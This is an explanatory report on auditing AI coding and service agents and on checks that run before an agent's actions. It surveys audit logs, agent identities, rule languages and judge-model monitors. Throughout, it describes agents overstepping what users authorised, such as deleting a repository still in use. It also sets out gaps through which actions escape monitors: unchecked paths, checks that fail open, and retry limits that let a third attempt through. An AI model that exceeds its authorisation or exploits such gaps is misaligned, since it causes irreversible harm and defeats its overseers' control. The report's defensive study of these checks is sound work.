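"Complete" is a very demanding standard, so teams outside the 6% may still see some of what their agents do. But the 35% are in a poor position, because they could tell that a laptop had contacted the code-hosting service but not whether it had read or deleted a repository.

Agents' calls to other programs are harder to watch than people's use of chatbots. In the same survey, 36% could not see any machine-to-machine AI traffic, and another 28% relied entirely on the security of their suppliers' platforms. An earlier Salt Security survey of 327 security professionals found a similar blind spot among 48.9% (Schwake, *The Era of Agentic Security is Here*, 2026; sample described in Salt Security, *As AI Agents Outpace Security, Most Organizations Face an Unsecured API Surge*, 2026). Schwake concludes that these organisations cannot monitor their agents. That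 does not quite follow, because a harness can keep its own record of tool calls even if nobody watches the network.

### On whose instruction the agents acted

An investigator who has found the deletion still needs to know who wanted it. In the Aembit survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* reports instead that they could not "very clearly" distinguish the two. If the survey answer used that wording, the 68% includes organisations that can usually tell the difference.

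According to the survey, one reason for the confusion is that agents run under shared service accounts at 43% of organisations and under human users' identities at 31%. At 52%, they use workload identities, which are accounts that belong to programs (the shares exceed 100% because an organisation can use several arrangements). When several programs share an account, its name in a log doesn't identify which program acted. When an agent uses a person's account, the log contains that person's name whether or not they knew about the action. Aembit explains that a system may be able to confirm that an action was authorised without showing whether a person or an agent started it.

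Gravitee found that only 17% of organisations give each agent its own identity. With separate identities, security teams could tell agents apart, but not who gave an instruction, because two people could use the same agent. In the Strata Identity survey, 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system" across all environments. Fewer may be able to find the person responsible, since tracing an action to a system would also count. In the same survey, 84% doubted that they would pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

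### Actions outside the record

Many companies watch AI traffic at a gateway, which records only what passes through it. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop can read files, run commands and delete folders, and only its exchanges with the model need to cross the network. GitHub, the code-hosting service, warns that its audit log leaves out session data from users' own machines, such as their local prompts to its coding assistant, Copilot. Some companies write hooks, small scripts that run whenever a given event occurs, to send those events to their own logging service.

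MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents through MCP, can also run on a laptop, and an engineer can often add one by editing a settings file. In Salt Security's survey, 32.9% had found an unauthorised, shadow or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, and 54.3% had found or suspected one. These figures include servers that IT knew about but had set up badly, so the share with unknown servers must be somewhat lower. Only 8% of organisations in the Cybersecurity Insiders survey had any policies governing MCP. The security team doesn't know to collect logs from a server that nobody has registered, and the server keeps logs only if its developer set it up to do so.

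When one agent calls another, the record of what happened is also split between them. Gravitee found that 97% of respondents run agents that call other agents, and 40% connect to other organisations' agents. ITPro reports that 77% of respondents to the Salt Security survey have agents that chain actions across other agents, tools and interfaces in sequences no single team designed. Suppose the tidying agent sends its list of old repositories to a second agent, which has permission to delete them. The hosting service records the second agent as the caller, and only the tidying agent's record contains the manager's words. Someone can reliably match the two records if the agents passed along a shared identifier. If the second agent belongs to a supplier, its record is on another company's computers.

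### The record of one deletion, field by field

Even a complete access log normally records an operation but not the instruction behind it. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists 29 fields for the deletion of a repository (`repo.destroy`). Many are identifiers, and none records what was requested or why. The table compares the useful fields with what a full audit trail would add in the billing example.

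| What an investigator needs to know | What the deletion entry holds | What a full audit trail adds |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | Event name, time, request method | The tool call as the model wrote it, and the service's reply |
| What it affected | Repository, organisation, whether the repository was public or private | What the agent did with the other thirty-nine repositories |
| Whose credentials did it | Account, access token and its permissions, program that sent the request, whether the account is a bot's | Which agent, which version of it and which session |
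| Who asked for it | Nothing beyond the account details | The manager's identity and exact words |
| What the agent had read | Nothing | The list of dates, and every file or message the agent had opened |
| Why nothing stopped it | The token's permissions | The result of any pre-action check, and the rule or person behind it |
| Which other agents took part | Nothing | Each handover, with a shared identifier |

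If the agent used the manager's token, the entry lists her as the actor, so she appears to have deleted the repository herself. The field for the sending program might show that it was the agent. A public rule for spotting such events, detection.fyi's *Github Delete Action Invoked*, tells the analyst to validate the "actor" field, but that does little to show whether a person or an agent acted when agents use people's credentials.

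GitHub has begun to close these gaps for its own agent. *Audit log events for agents* describes three fields, which mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the agent's session, and identify the person who initiated the event. Security teams can use them to trace an effect back to the instruction that caused it. The guide's method for finding agent activity is to search for Copilot, so another company's agent using the manager's token would probably leave only the ordinary entry.

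Each commit, or saved change, by the Copilot coding agent now contains a permanent link to the full session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). This wouldn't help trace the deletion of the billing repository, because deleting a repository is not a commit and also removes the earlier commits with their links.

GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July two ways for certain enterprise customers to get prompts, responses and tool calls. A company can have the data sent continuously to its own security log, or request it when needed, but requests cover only the last 48 hours. The ordinary audit log keeps events for 180 days. After nine days, finance could still get the entry for the deletion, but could no longer request the session data behind it. To have that data, the company would have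 needed to turn on continuous streaming before the deletion. GitHub trims the text of any streamed record over one megabyte and marks it as truncated.

### What a record can prove

A full record of a session doesn't establish why the agent acted. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 71 works on recording and checking what agents do. They distinguish a trace, which is a collection of recorded items, from *execution provenance*, a graph that also records how the items relate. Some nodes in the graph are pieces of content, such as a request or a tool's output, and others are events, such as a tool call. The links between nodes record specific relationships, such as a call using a document or generating a result. Order in time doesn't count as a link, because an agent may read a file just before a deletion that has nothing to do with the file.

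How far an investigator can rely on a link depends on where it came from. Wang and colleagues call a link *instrumented* if the harness or other software running the agent recorded it, *inferred* if a person or a model worked it out later, and *declared* if the agent reported it. In the billing example, the harness can record that the model received the list of dates and then requested the deletion. The claim that the fourteen-month gap caused the request is an inference, which the company could test by rerunning the session in a sandbox with a more recent date. The agent's statement that it deleted the repository because it looked unused is a declaration, the weakest evidence of the three.

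The same test helps distinguish a mistake from a prompt injection. If the agent had also read a file containing a planted instruction, the log would show that it read the file, but not whether it would have left the repository alone otherwise. Rerunning the session without the file could provide evidence, but one rerun wouldn't settle the question because a model may respond differently to the same input.

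Records also need protection from later changes. Wang and colleagues distinguish a record that software simply writes to a log from one that is *tamper-evident*, so that alterations show, or *attested*, which further guarantees its origin. The descriptions of observability and provenance systems they examined reported no such protections, so an auditor has to trust whoever holds the log. This may not apply to commercial products, because they gathered their works by following citations from fifteen starting points and do not claim to have found everything. They also rely more on papers without peer review for observability than for other subjects.

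### Standards for recording agents

Companies could join their records more easily if every harness and tool used the same names for the same events. The main open effort towards this is OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what happens inside software. It records each operation as a *span*, and related spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool, so the tidying session would appear as one agent span with a tool span for the deletion.

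Version 1.39 added the conventions for MCP, according to Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026). They include what TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* calls context propagation, which means passing an identifier along with a request so that the records at both ends can be joined. This could link the tidying agent's record to the deleting agent's, if both agents use the conventions and pass the identifier on.

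The agent and MCP conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, with no public date for a stable version, and TrueFoundry advises companies to adopt them without assuming that the names are fixed. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the model's provider, but *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that existing recording tools built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep using their old version by default. Two tools in one company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss the records that use the other.

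The standard conventions also leave out the text of prompts and responses by default because it is sensitive, according to OpenObserve, which sells software for storing such records. That text is the most useful part of the record, but a log of everything an agent reads would contain copies of customer data, contracts and perhaps passwords. If a company keeps the default, its record of the deletion can meet the standard without including the manager's request. A company has to decide in advance which agents' text it will keep, for how long, and who may read it.

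### Why confidence exceeds what teams can show

Illumio's 84% and 49% come from the same survey, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. Much of it may come from the word "every" in the narrower question. A respondent with good records of most agents can fairly claim visibility, but would have to answer "no" to the narrower question if the records of even one agent were poor.

The more agents a company has, the less likely it is to be able to trace all of them. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being able to fully trace any given agent, independently of the others. With ten agents, the chance that it can trace all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty it is about 12%, close to Salt Security's 12.5%. Real agents are not independent, since those on one platform tend to share the same logging, but the calculation shows that few companies may be able to trace all their agents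 even if most agents have good records. The gaps still matter, because an agent with poor records may be the one that deletes something.

People also judge their visibility by the agents they know about, so a team that never searches for shadow agents has less reason to doubt its visibility than a team that searches and finds some.

Having data also doesn't mean a team can answer a question with it. The 64.5% who would need hours or days to reconstruct yesterday's actions evidently have some records, but spread across several systems that use different account names and formats. They might reasonably tell one survey that they have visibility and another that they can't trace an agent's full path.

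Between April and October 2026, the share of Gravitee's survey respondents who felt "very prepared" to respond to an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%, although the share of agents they monitored and secured barely changed. Some of the fall may reflect a change in who answered. More respondents may also have tried to investigate an incident by then.

A company can check how much its security team can see by picking a real deletion from last month and timing how long it takes to find the agent, the session and the person who asked for it. The surveys report only respondents' estimates of how such a test would go.

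## How does a check before the action work?

Between the model's request and the tool call itself, a pre-action check has to gather facts and reach a decision. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, give the steps as an algorithm for a harness that runs on the user's own computer:

1. The harness puts each call into a standard form, with an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments and facts about the tool, such as whether it only reads data. It returns malformed calls to the model with an error message.
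2. It compares the call with its policy and the current state of the session, and decides to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.
3. It records the decision.
4. It runs the calls that passed and returns their results to the model. If it denied a call, the model gets a message about that too.

The model receives the refusal, so it can carry on with the rest of the task. The tidying agent might skip the billing repository and go on to the next name.

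Agentao applies its rules in order. It first refuses anything that its fixed safety checks rule out, then any change if the session is read-only, then anything forbidden for this run. It then applies the rules of the user or the surrounding application, where the first match decides. A general rule that allows repository operations therefore can't override a ban on deletions for this run. If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person about tools marked as needing confirmation and allows the rest. This last step allows some calls that no rule covers, although Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative and write that it refuses ambiguous cases.

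A check can also go wrong when it relies on facts that are out of date. A model can request several calls at once, and the algorithm decides on all of them before it runs any. Suppose the company allows three deletions per session and counts only those already carried out. If the tidying agent requests forty deletions in one batch, the count is still zero at each decision, so all forty pass.

### A rule for the billing repository

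Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions to check and a response to enforce. A rule in this style for the billing example could be:

```
rule @inspect_repository_deletion
trigger
  delete_repository
check
  !named_by_user
  changed_on_any_branch_within(90)
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and a rule applies only if all its conditions are true. This rule holds a deletion if the manager didn't name the repository and somebody has changed any of its branches in the last 90 days. It would have saved the billing program if the two engineers had worked on their side branches in that time. Otherwise it would have allowed the deletion, because finance runs the program once a year and never changes it. To hold the deletion when either condition is true, the company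 would need two rules with one condition each.

Each condition is a short function, usually in Python, that returns true or false. It receives the user's request and the agent's steps so far, which is enough to tell whether the manager named the repository. A function that needs the dates of the side branches has to fetch them, because the hosting service gave the agent only the date of the main version. That check works only if someone realised beforehand that the dates would matter.

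AgentSpec offers four responses:

- `stop` ends the agent's whole task.
- `user_inspection` asks a person, and ends the task if the person refuses.
- `invoke_action` runs an operation that the company chose in advance, which could archive the repository instead of deleting it.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and has it plan a different step.

Ending the task is a drastic response to one bad deletion out of forty, but it protects the other repositories if the agent has misunderstood its job. A milder option is to suggest a correction. In *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), the check still blocks or holds a risky command but also suggests a safer version, such as narrower access rights for a folder that the agent was about to open to everyone.

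AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes. A check on the result cannot stop the action that produced it, but it can change what the agent does next.

### What the decision can depend on

The simplest checks use permissions fixed before the agent starts. Agentao has modes for reading only, planning, changes within one project, and full access. The read-only mode would have protected the billing repository, but it would also have stopped the agent from tidying anything. An allow-list is a little more flexible. Wang, Poskitt and Sun give a robot a list of things it may pour water onto, such as houseplants, and stop it from pouring onto anything else. This protects unfamiliar objects by default, but it also wrongly stops the robot from watering any plant that nobody listed.

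Neither kind of list accounts for what the user wanted, so either can allow an action that "technically fits its permissions but violates intent" (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control*, 2026).

Rules that check a call's arguments and the system's state can be more selective, as in the AgentSpec example. AgentTrust has 170 rules and 42 patterns, which mostly examine the text of commands. Because the same command can be written in many ways, AgentTrust first rewrites it in plainer forms without running it. It then checks every form and keeps the most severe result, so rewriting can reveal risks without hiding any.

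A check can also track where the data in a call came from. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) reviews several systems that do this. One of them, CaMeL, trusts the user's request, uses it to work out what the agent may do, and then restricts how other data can influence the agent's actions. Tracking the source helps most against prompt injection. If the instruction to delete the billing repository came from a text file, the check can refuse the call for that reason, even though the call looks ordinary.

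Tracking is less useful when the agent makes a mistake. The agent gets the name of every repository it deletes from the hosting service's list, which is also outside data, so a strict rule would hold every deletion. If the company marked the list as trusted, the check would no longer catch the agent choosing the wrong repository from it.

A second model can judge questions that depend on the conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check called JevAct. To set it up, a language model turns a company's written policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code for anything that can be settled from the tool records, such as dates and amounts. When the agent proposes a change, the code runs and a separate model estimates the probability of each answer. If the check finds a problem, it discards the proposal and gives the agent the reason. The agent can then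 correct the call, ask the user for missing information or explain why it can't fulfil the request.

JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. Suppose the question is whether the manager asked for this repository to be deleted, and the judge puts the probability at 30%. JevAct counts that as a "yes", so this answer doesn't block the deletion. The threshold avoids blocking legitimate actions because of uncertain judgements, which makes sense for many office tasks. For an irreversible deletion, a company may prefer to require a high probability of "yes" before allowing it.

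The wording of the questions can also introduce errors. An early version of one telecoms question treated a troubleshooting step as settled if the customer was not travelling, a condition that looked true whenever nobody had mentioned travel. The remedy was an instruction to treat any condition nobody has discussed as still open. In the billing example, "no one uses this repository" could likewise look true because finance never came up.

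### NEXUS: rules, a risk score and memory

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence in one check. The check examines a plan, which is an ordered list of proposed tool calls. Each step lists the tool, its arguments, the permissions it needs, the type of system it affects and its estimated cost, and is marked if it is sensitive or irreversible. The check also receives the agent's available permissions, its remaining budget and the earlier tool results.

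The plan is checked against nine fixed rules. Six cover permissions, irreversible actions, access to sensitive data, network access, budget limits and suspicious patterns. The other three flag changes that weaken security settings, operations on a broad pattern of files or data, and privileged operations triggered by untrusted input. A separate inspector searches the arguments for passwords and other credentials, sensitive file paths, sensitive database fields and suspicious web addresses. Each finding has a severity from low to critical.

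The risk score comes from *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of features into a number between 0 and 1. The nine features include the length of the plan, its total cost, the number of steps of each type, and whether any step is irreversible, sensitive or a deletion. Hossain and colleagues then adjust the scores on held-back examples so that, ideally, about 80% of the plans with a score of 0.8 are unsafe. They generated those examples from templates, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same risk among a company's own plans.

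NEXUS goes down the following list and uses the first line that applies:

| Findings | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical findings | Block |
| One critical finding, score at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical finding, score below 0.75 | Ask a person to confirm |
| A high-severity finding | Ask a person to confirm |
| A medium-severity finding | Return the plan for revision |
| No such finding, score at least 0.70 | Ask a person to confirm |
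| Anything else | Allow |

Suppose the plan to delete the billing repository has one critical finding, for an irreversible action. NEXUS blocks the plan if the score is 0.8 and refers it to a person if the score is 0.6. Either way, the repository isn't deleted yet. The score mainly determines how firmly NEXUS responds to a danger the rules have already found.

The billing repository gets the same score as one that is truly abandoned if neither is marked as sensitive and deleting them costs the same, because all nine features are then identical. The rule for irreversible actions also won't apply if someone has marked the deletion step as reversible. When a harmful and a harmless request lead to the same tool calls, as in some of the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the plan doesn't show which request was harmful.

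Checking a whole plan can reveal a harmful combination of steps, but many agents decide on each step only after seeing the last result. NEXUS therefore also keeps a session memory of the sensitive items the agent has come across, the permissions it has used, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total cost. If the agent read the customer list an hour ago, the check can consider that when the agent tries to give a contractor access to a shared folder. In sessions that Hossain and colleagues wrote to test the memory, NEXUS caught every harmful last step with it and none without it.

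### Where the check stands

A company can place a check in the harness, at a gateway between the harness and its tools, in the target system, or in the operating system of the computer that runs the agent. The check's location determines what it can inspect and which actions reach it.

In the billing example, a harness has the manager's words, the agent's earlier calls and the name of the repository. A gateway receives the request to delete but normally not the conversation that led to it. The hosting service has a record of the dates of all the branches and can identify whose credentials the agent is using, but it doesn't have the manager's request. The operating system can detect only a connection to the hosting service's address.

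Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can have an effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a separate program on the same computer or a job that runs later under a scheduler. They work out which of these paths cross the point of control in eight designs, one of which has no check. The table gives their results for five designs and leaves out paths where the answer depends on how a company sets up the system.

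| Place of the check | What it can inspect | Paths checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | Content and headers of each request | 1 |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with direct network connections blocked | Content and headers of each request | 3 |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments, session | 5 |
| Harness and gateway together | All of the above | 5 |
| Operating system | File paths, network addresses, history of running programs | 13 |

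Adding a gateway to a harness gives the check more information about the calls it already covers, but does not extend it to new paths. The operating system covers most paths but has the least information about what each action means. It also records activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

These totals don't measure the share of an agent's actions that a check covers. If the tidying agent can reach the hosting service only through a gateway, a check there covers every deletion, even though it handles only one path in 15. The totals also depend on how the paths are divided up. Toyoda and colleagues place the file operations of a coding agent's own editing tools outside the harness's checks, but they write that a tool call exists in these cases. A harness can check that call before it runs the tool, as Agentao does, but it can't confirm that the tool then opens only the file named in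 the call.

To test their reasoning, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions without a model and compared each check's records with those of a sensor in the operating system. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table is unconfirmed. With checks in both the harness and a gateway, all seven tool calls reached a check. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect without one.

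In the operating system, a research tool called ActPlane checked seven of those other eight actions but none of the seven tool calls. It could have checked far more from that position, but a check in the operating system covers only the kinds of event that its developers have connected it to. If the harness, gateway and operating-system checks had run together and performed as they did separately, they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. These figures measure only coverage, because an action counts as checked even if the check makes the wrong decision.

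None of the eight designs puts the check in the target system, although a check there can cover requests that arrive by any path. Every deletion of a repository happens at the hosting service, so a limit on deletions there also applies to shadow agents, as long as their credentials are subject to it. For files on the agent's own computer, the target system is the operating system, and a check there has the same advantage. A company that wants both broad coverage and a comparison with the manager's request needs checks in at least two places.

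Toyoda and colleagues classified products, largely from documentation, and found that most have checks at a gateway or in the harness. The coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI have permission modes in the harness, and a company can add a gateway to Claude Code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses sandboxes, which prevent certain operations. Microsoft's Agent 365 sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that applies policy at the moment of the call. Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents, has checks on both the tool call and the tool's response. Checking the response can catch a planted instruction before the model reads it.

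### When the check does not answer

A check can fail to reach a decision because a judge model takes too long, a rule's code crashes, or the service that holds the facts is offline. The check *fails open* if the action then goes ahead, and *fails closed* if it doesn't.

AgentTrust fails closed. If its judge times out or returns something unreadable, or if the check crashes, the verdict is "review", which holds the action for a person or a second policy. Yang wrote 13 automated tests to catch later code changes that alter this or related behaviour.

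If the check works but no rule or pattern matches, AgentTrust allows the action by default, although a company can change the default to "review". Most of an agent's commands are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, so holding every unmatched command would stop a lot of ordinary work. But the default would also allow a deletion through a new tool that no rule covers.

JevAct objects at most twice, each time returning the proposed change to the agent. After the second objection, it tells the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again. Whatever the agent proposes next runs without a check. *Think Before You Act* justifies this limit on the grounds that a check should not be able to block an agent indefinitely. The limit may be acceptable for changing an airline booking, one of the tasks in the paper's tests, but it is a poor choice for deleting a repository, because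 the deletion will run if the agent requests it a third time.

Failing closed also has a drawback, because an outage of the check stops the agents that depend on it. A company could treat actions differently, letting agents go on reading files while the judge is offline but holding deletions and payments until it is back.

A check can also be missing without anyone noticing. ActPlane failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a routine update could disable this kind of protection. Before each measurement, they sent an action that the policy should refuse, and continued only after confirming that it was refused and that the refusal was recorded. A company can run a similar test after every update by having an agent try to delete an empty test repository. Repeating the test with the judge disconnected would show whether the check allows or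 blocks actions when the judge is unavailable.

### What a monitor cannot guarantee

Even a check that never fails and covers every path can't enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only the past steps and the proposed one, so it can't enforce a policy that depends on what the program will do later or what it might have done in other circumstances.

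Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run of the program separately and meets two further conditions. Write p(σ) if a run σ is acceptable and ¬p(σ) if it isn't:

- Nothing that happens later can make an unacceptable run acceptable. If ¬p(τ), then ¬p(τσ) for every continuation σ, where τσ is τ followed by σ.
- Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps. If ¬p(σ), then ¬p(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

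Policies that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*, and they require that some specified bad thing never happens. "The agent must not delete a repository without permission" is an example, because a run violates it at a definite step. Another example, from Schneider, is that a program must not send any message after it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program first reads a file, and then blocks every message. The session memory in NEXUS has a similar function, though it stores more.

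A monitor cannot precisely enforce a policy that no secret information may leak, because it observes only the run that took place. Whether a message leaks something also depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on messages after reading a file. That prevents this kind of leak but also causes false blocks, because many of the blocked messages would have contained nothing secret.

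A monitor also can't compel a program to do something. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has received a payment. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller may do nothing. Similarly, a check can block an agent from deleting a repository until a backup exists, but halting the agent can't ensure that the owner receives a notice afterwards. A check that can carry out its own actions, as with AgentSpec's `invoke_action`, could send the notice itself, which the monitors Schneider studied can't do.

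Some bad events are also outside the monitor's control. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. The billing program raises the same problem. The company wants nobody to need a repository after an agent has deleted it, but that policy is broken only when finance tries to run the program nine days later, too late to block the deletion. The company has to enforce a stricter rule at the time of deletion, such as requiring agreement from everyone who has used the repository in the past two years, and accept that this will delay some harmless deletions.

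Schneider's analysis also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step. The ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, some of which are, in Schneider's words, "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If an agent can send email through both a tool server and the command line, the definition has to cover both, and a check has to run on each path.

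## How often do checks before the action succeed, and what do they cost?

The most useful error rates from everyday work come from Anthropic, which tested the automatic check in its coding agent, Claude Code, on its own employees' tool calls. In a sample of 10,000 ordinary calls, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Both rates depend heavily on the test. In two other tests, the same check missed 11% and 81% of harmful actions.

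### One check, three tests

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. For most other actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged, using written reasoning. The quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. On 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company, the two stages missed 5.7%.

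In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) but didn't mention overwriting the shared history.

The 17% is only about nine misses out of 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. But they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

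The 81% comes from an outside test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used 128 scenarios based on four tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling computing jobs, and varied how specific the request was and how much the action could affect. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Another model labelled the actions, with some human verification.

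Anthropic found that most of this check's misses came from deciding what the user had agreed to, which is hard when the request is vague. A better model would have prevented only some of the misses, because simpler rules allowed 93 of the 253 actions before they reached the model. Based on the published percentages, those 93 actions included 51 of the 115 misses.

The 11% miss rate comes from a coding study in which Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053. Such commands are easier to judge than overreach because the judgment depends little on what the user meant.

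### When a check helps the agent finish its task

A check can increase the share of tasks that an agent completes, because a forbidden change often ruins the task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, as an airline's customer-service agent on 50 tasks from τ²-bench. In this benchmark, a simulated customer asks for help and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

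Reddy and colleagues then added four fixed rules that compare each proposed change with the booking records. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken permit it. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a rule blocked a proposed change. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the rules, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

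The rules differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as right if the correct solution also avoids the change:

| Rule | Blocks | Right blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the policy | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage must match the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count must not change | 9 | 9 |

In a test with five rules, removing the passenger-count rule raised the success rate slightly, even though all nine of the blocks made by that rule were correct. The increase may be due to chance, but an agent can also fail to find a permitted alternative after a refusal. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal, so it didn't make the forbidden change but never helped the customer.

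A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four rules. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat this test, and the gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. A rule blocked something in 43 of the 250 runs, which suggests the model still attempted forbidden changes.

Similar rules for a shop didn't help, because the shop's tools already refuse forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that chance could explain, and a mistake in the added rules also blocked some corrected requests. On eight airline tasks with many policy violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12, so choosing favourable tasks would have made the method look much better. All of these results may be somewhat too favourable, because Reddy and colleagues tested the rules on the same tasks they used to select them.

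*Think Before You Act* also tested its check, JevAct, on the airline tasks, with less consistent results. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four models and fell for two. In telecoms support, it rose for all eight models, by 16.9 points on average. However, the telecoms version of the check also stops agents from giving up too early, so much of this gain may be unrelated to harmful actions. The gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

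Any refusal gives the agent a second try, which might improve its work even if the check's reasons are worthless. To test this, the study rejected every proposed change once, whatever its merits. It used GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, with one run per task:

| Check | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change rejected once | 50.0% |
| Judge model only | 57.1% |
| Code checks on records only | 68.0% |
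| Code checks and judge model | 72.0% |

For GPT-4.1, the content of the check mattered, and the code checks appear to account for most of the improvement. With gpt-oss-120b, however, the full check helped only as much as rejecting every change once. Both raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%.

A check can help an agent solve more tasks and still miss most wrong actions. In a separate test on 260 recorded airline changes, JevAct's judge model flagged 32 of the 101 wrong changes and 2 of the 159 correct ones. The judge's questions covered the airline's policy but not what the customer had asked for, so even correct answers would not have exposed 42 of the wrong changes.

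### Fixed rules compared with a model

Adding a model to a set of rules usually catches more harmful actions but also blocks more safe ones. Yang measured this for AgentTrust on 630 scenarios, which included software development, server administration and attacks. The rules alone missed 6.4% of dangerous actions and flagged 2.1% of safe ones. The combined version also sent any action the rules didn't block to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. This cut misses to 0.3% but raised false flags to 4.8%. The model flagged some routine jobs, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the company's normal practice.

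A check can avoid one kind of error entirely and still make the other kind often. In the same test, a list of 50 forbidden text patterns never flagged a safe action but missed 85.2% of dangerous ones. NeMo Guardrails, a tool designed mainly for chatbots, missed no dangerous actions but flagged 98.4% of safe ones.

AgentTrust would probably do worse on new cases, because Yang added rules after seeing which of these scenarios the system had missed. This has less effect on the measured benefit of rewriting disguised commands in plainer forms. Without that step, the rules missed 15.7% of dangerous actions instead of 6.4%.

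NEXUS also did worse on cases its rules didn't anticipate. Hossain and colleagues wrote 200 such cases, 35 of them harmless, and NEXUS blocked or held 16 of the 35. It allowed 6 of the 71 plans it should have blocked. NEXUS did hardly better than guessing on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which harmful and harmless requests often use the same tools. The published rates imply that NEXUS flagged about 124 of 176 harmful plans and 120 of 176 harmless ones.

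It can also be hard to tell whether a shell command, a typed instruction to a computer's operating system, is harmful. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project where the same command removes the source code and its history. The paper's check, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container without network access and records what changed. A model then decides whether to keep the changes or restore the earlier state.

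Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each task with a harmless twin, which has the same request and command but a tool that does no harm. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless twins.

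The hidden-tool tasks suit Caper well because checks that read only the command can't distinguish the twins. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another team's benchmark, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems. Caper also can't send an email as a test and then undo it, so it blocks network connections and reports that the command attempted one.

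### Harm made of ordinary steps

Checking calls one at a time misses some harm. If the same call occurs in both harmless and harmful sequences, a check that considers only that call must give the same answer in both, so it either misses the harm or blocks the harmless work. A better model doesn't solve this if it still receives only the one call.

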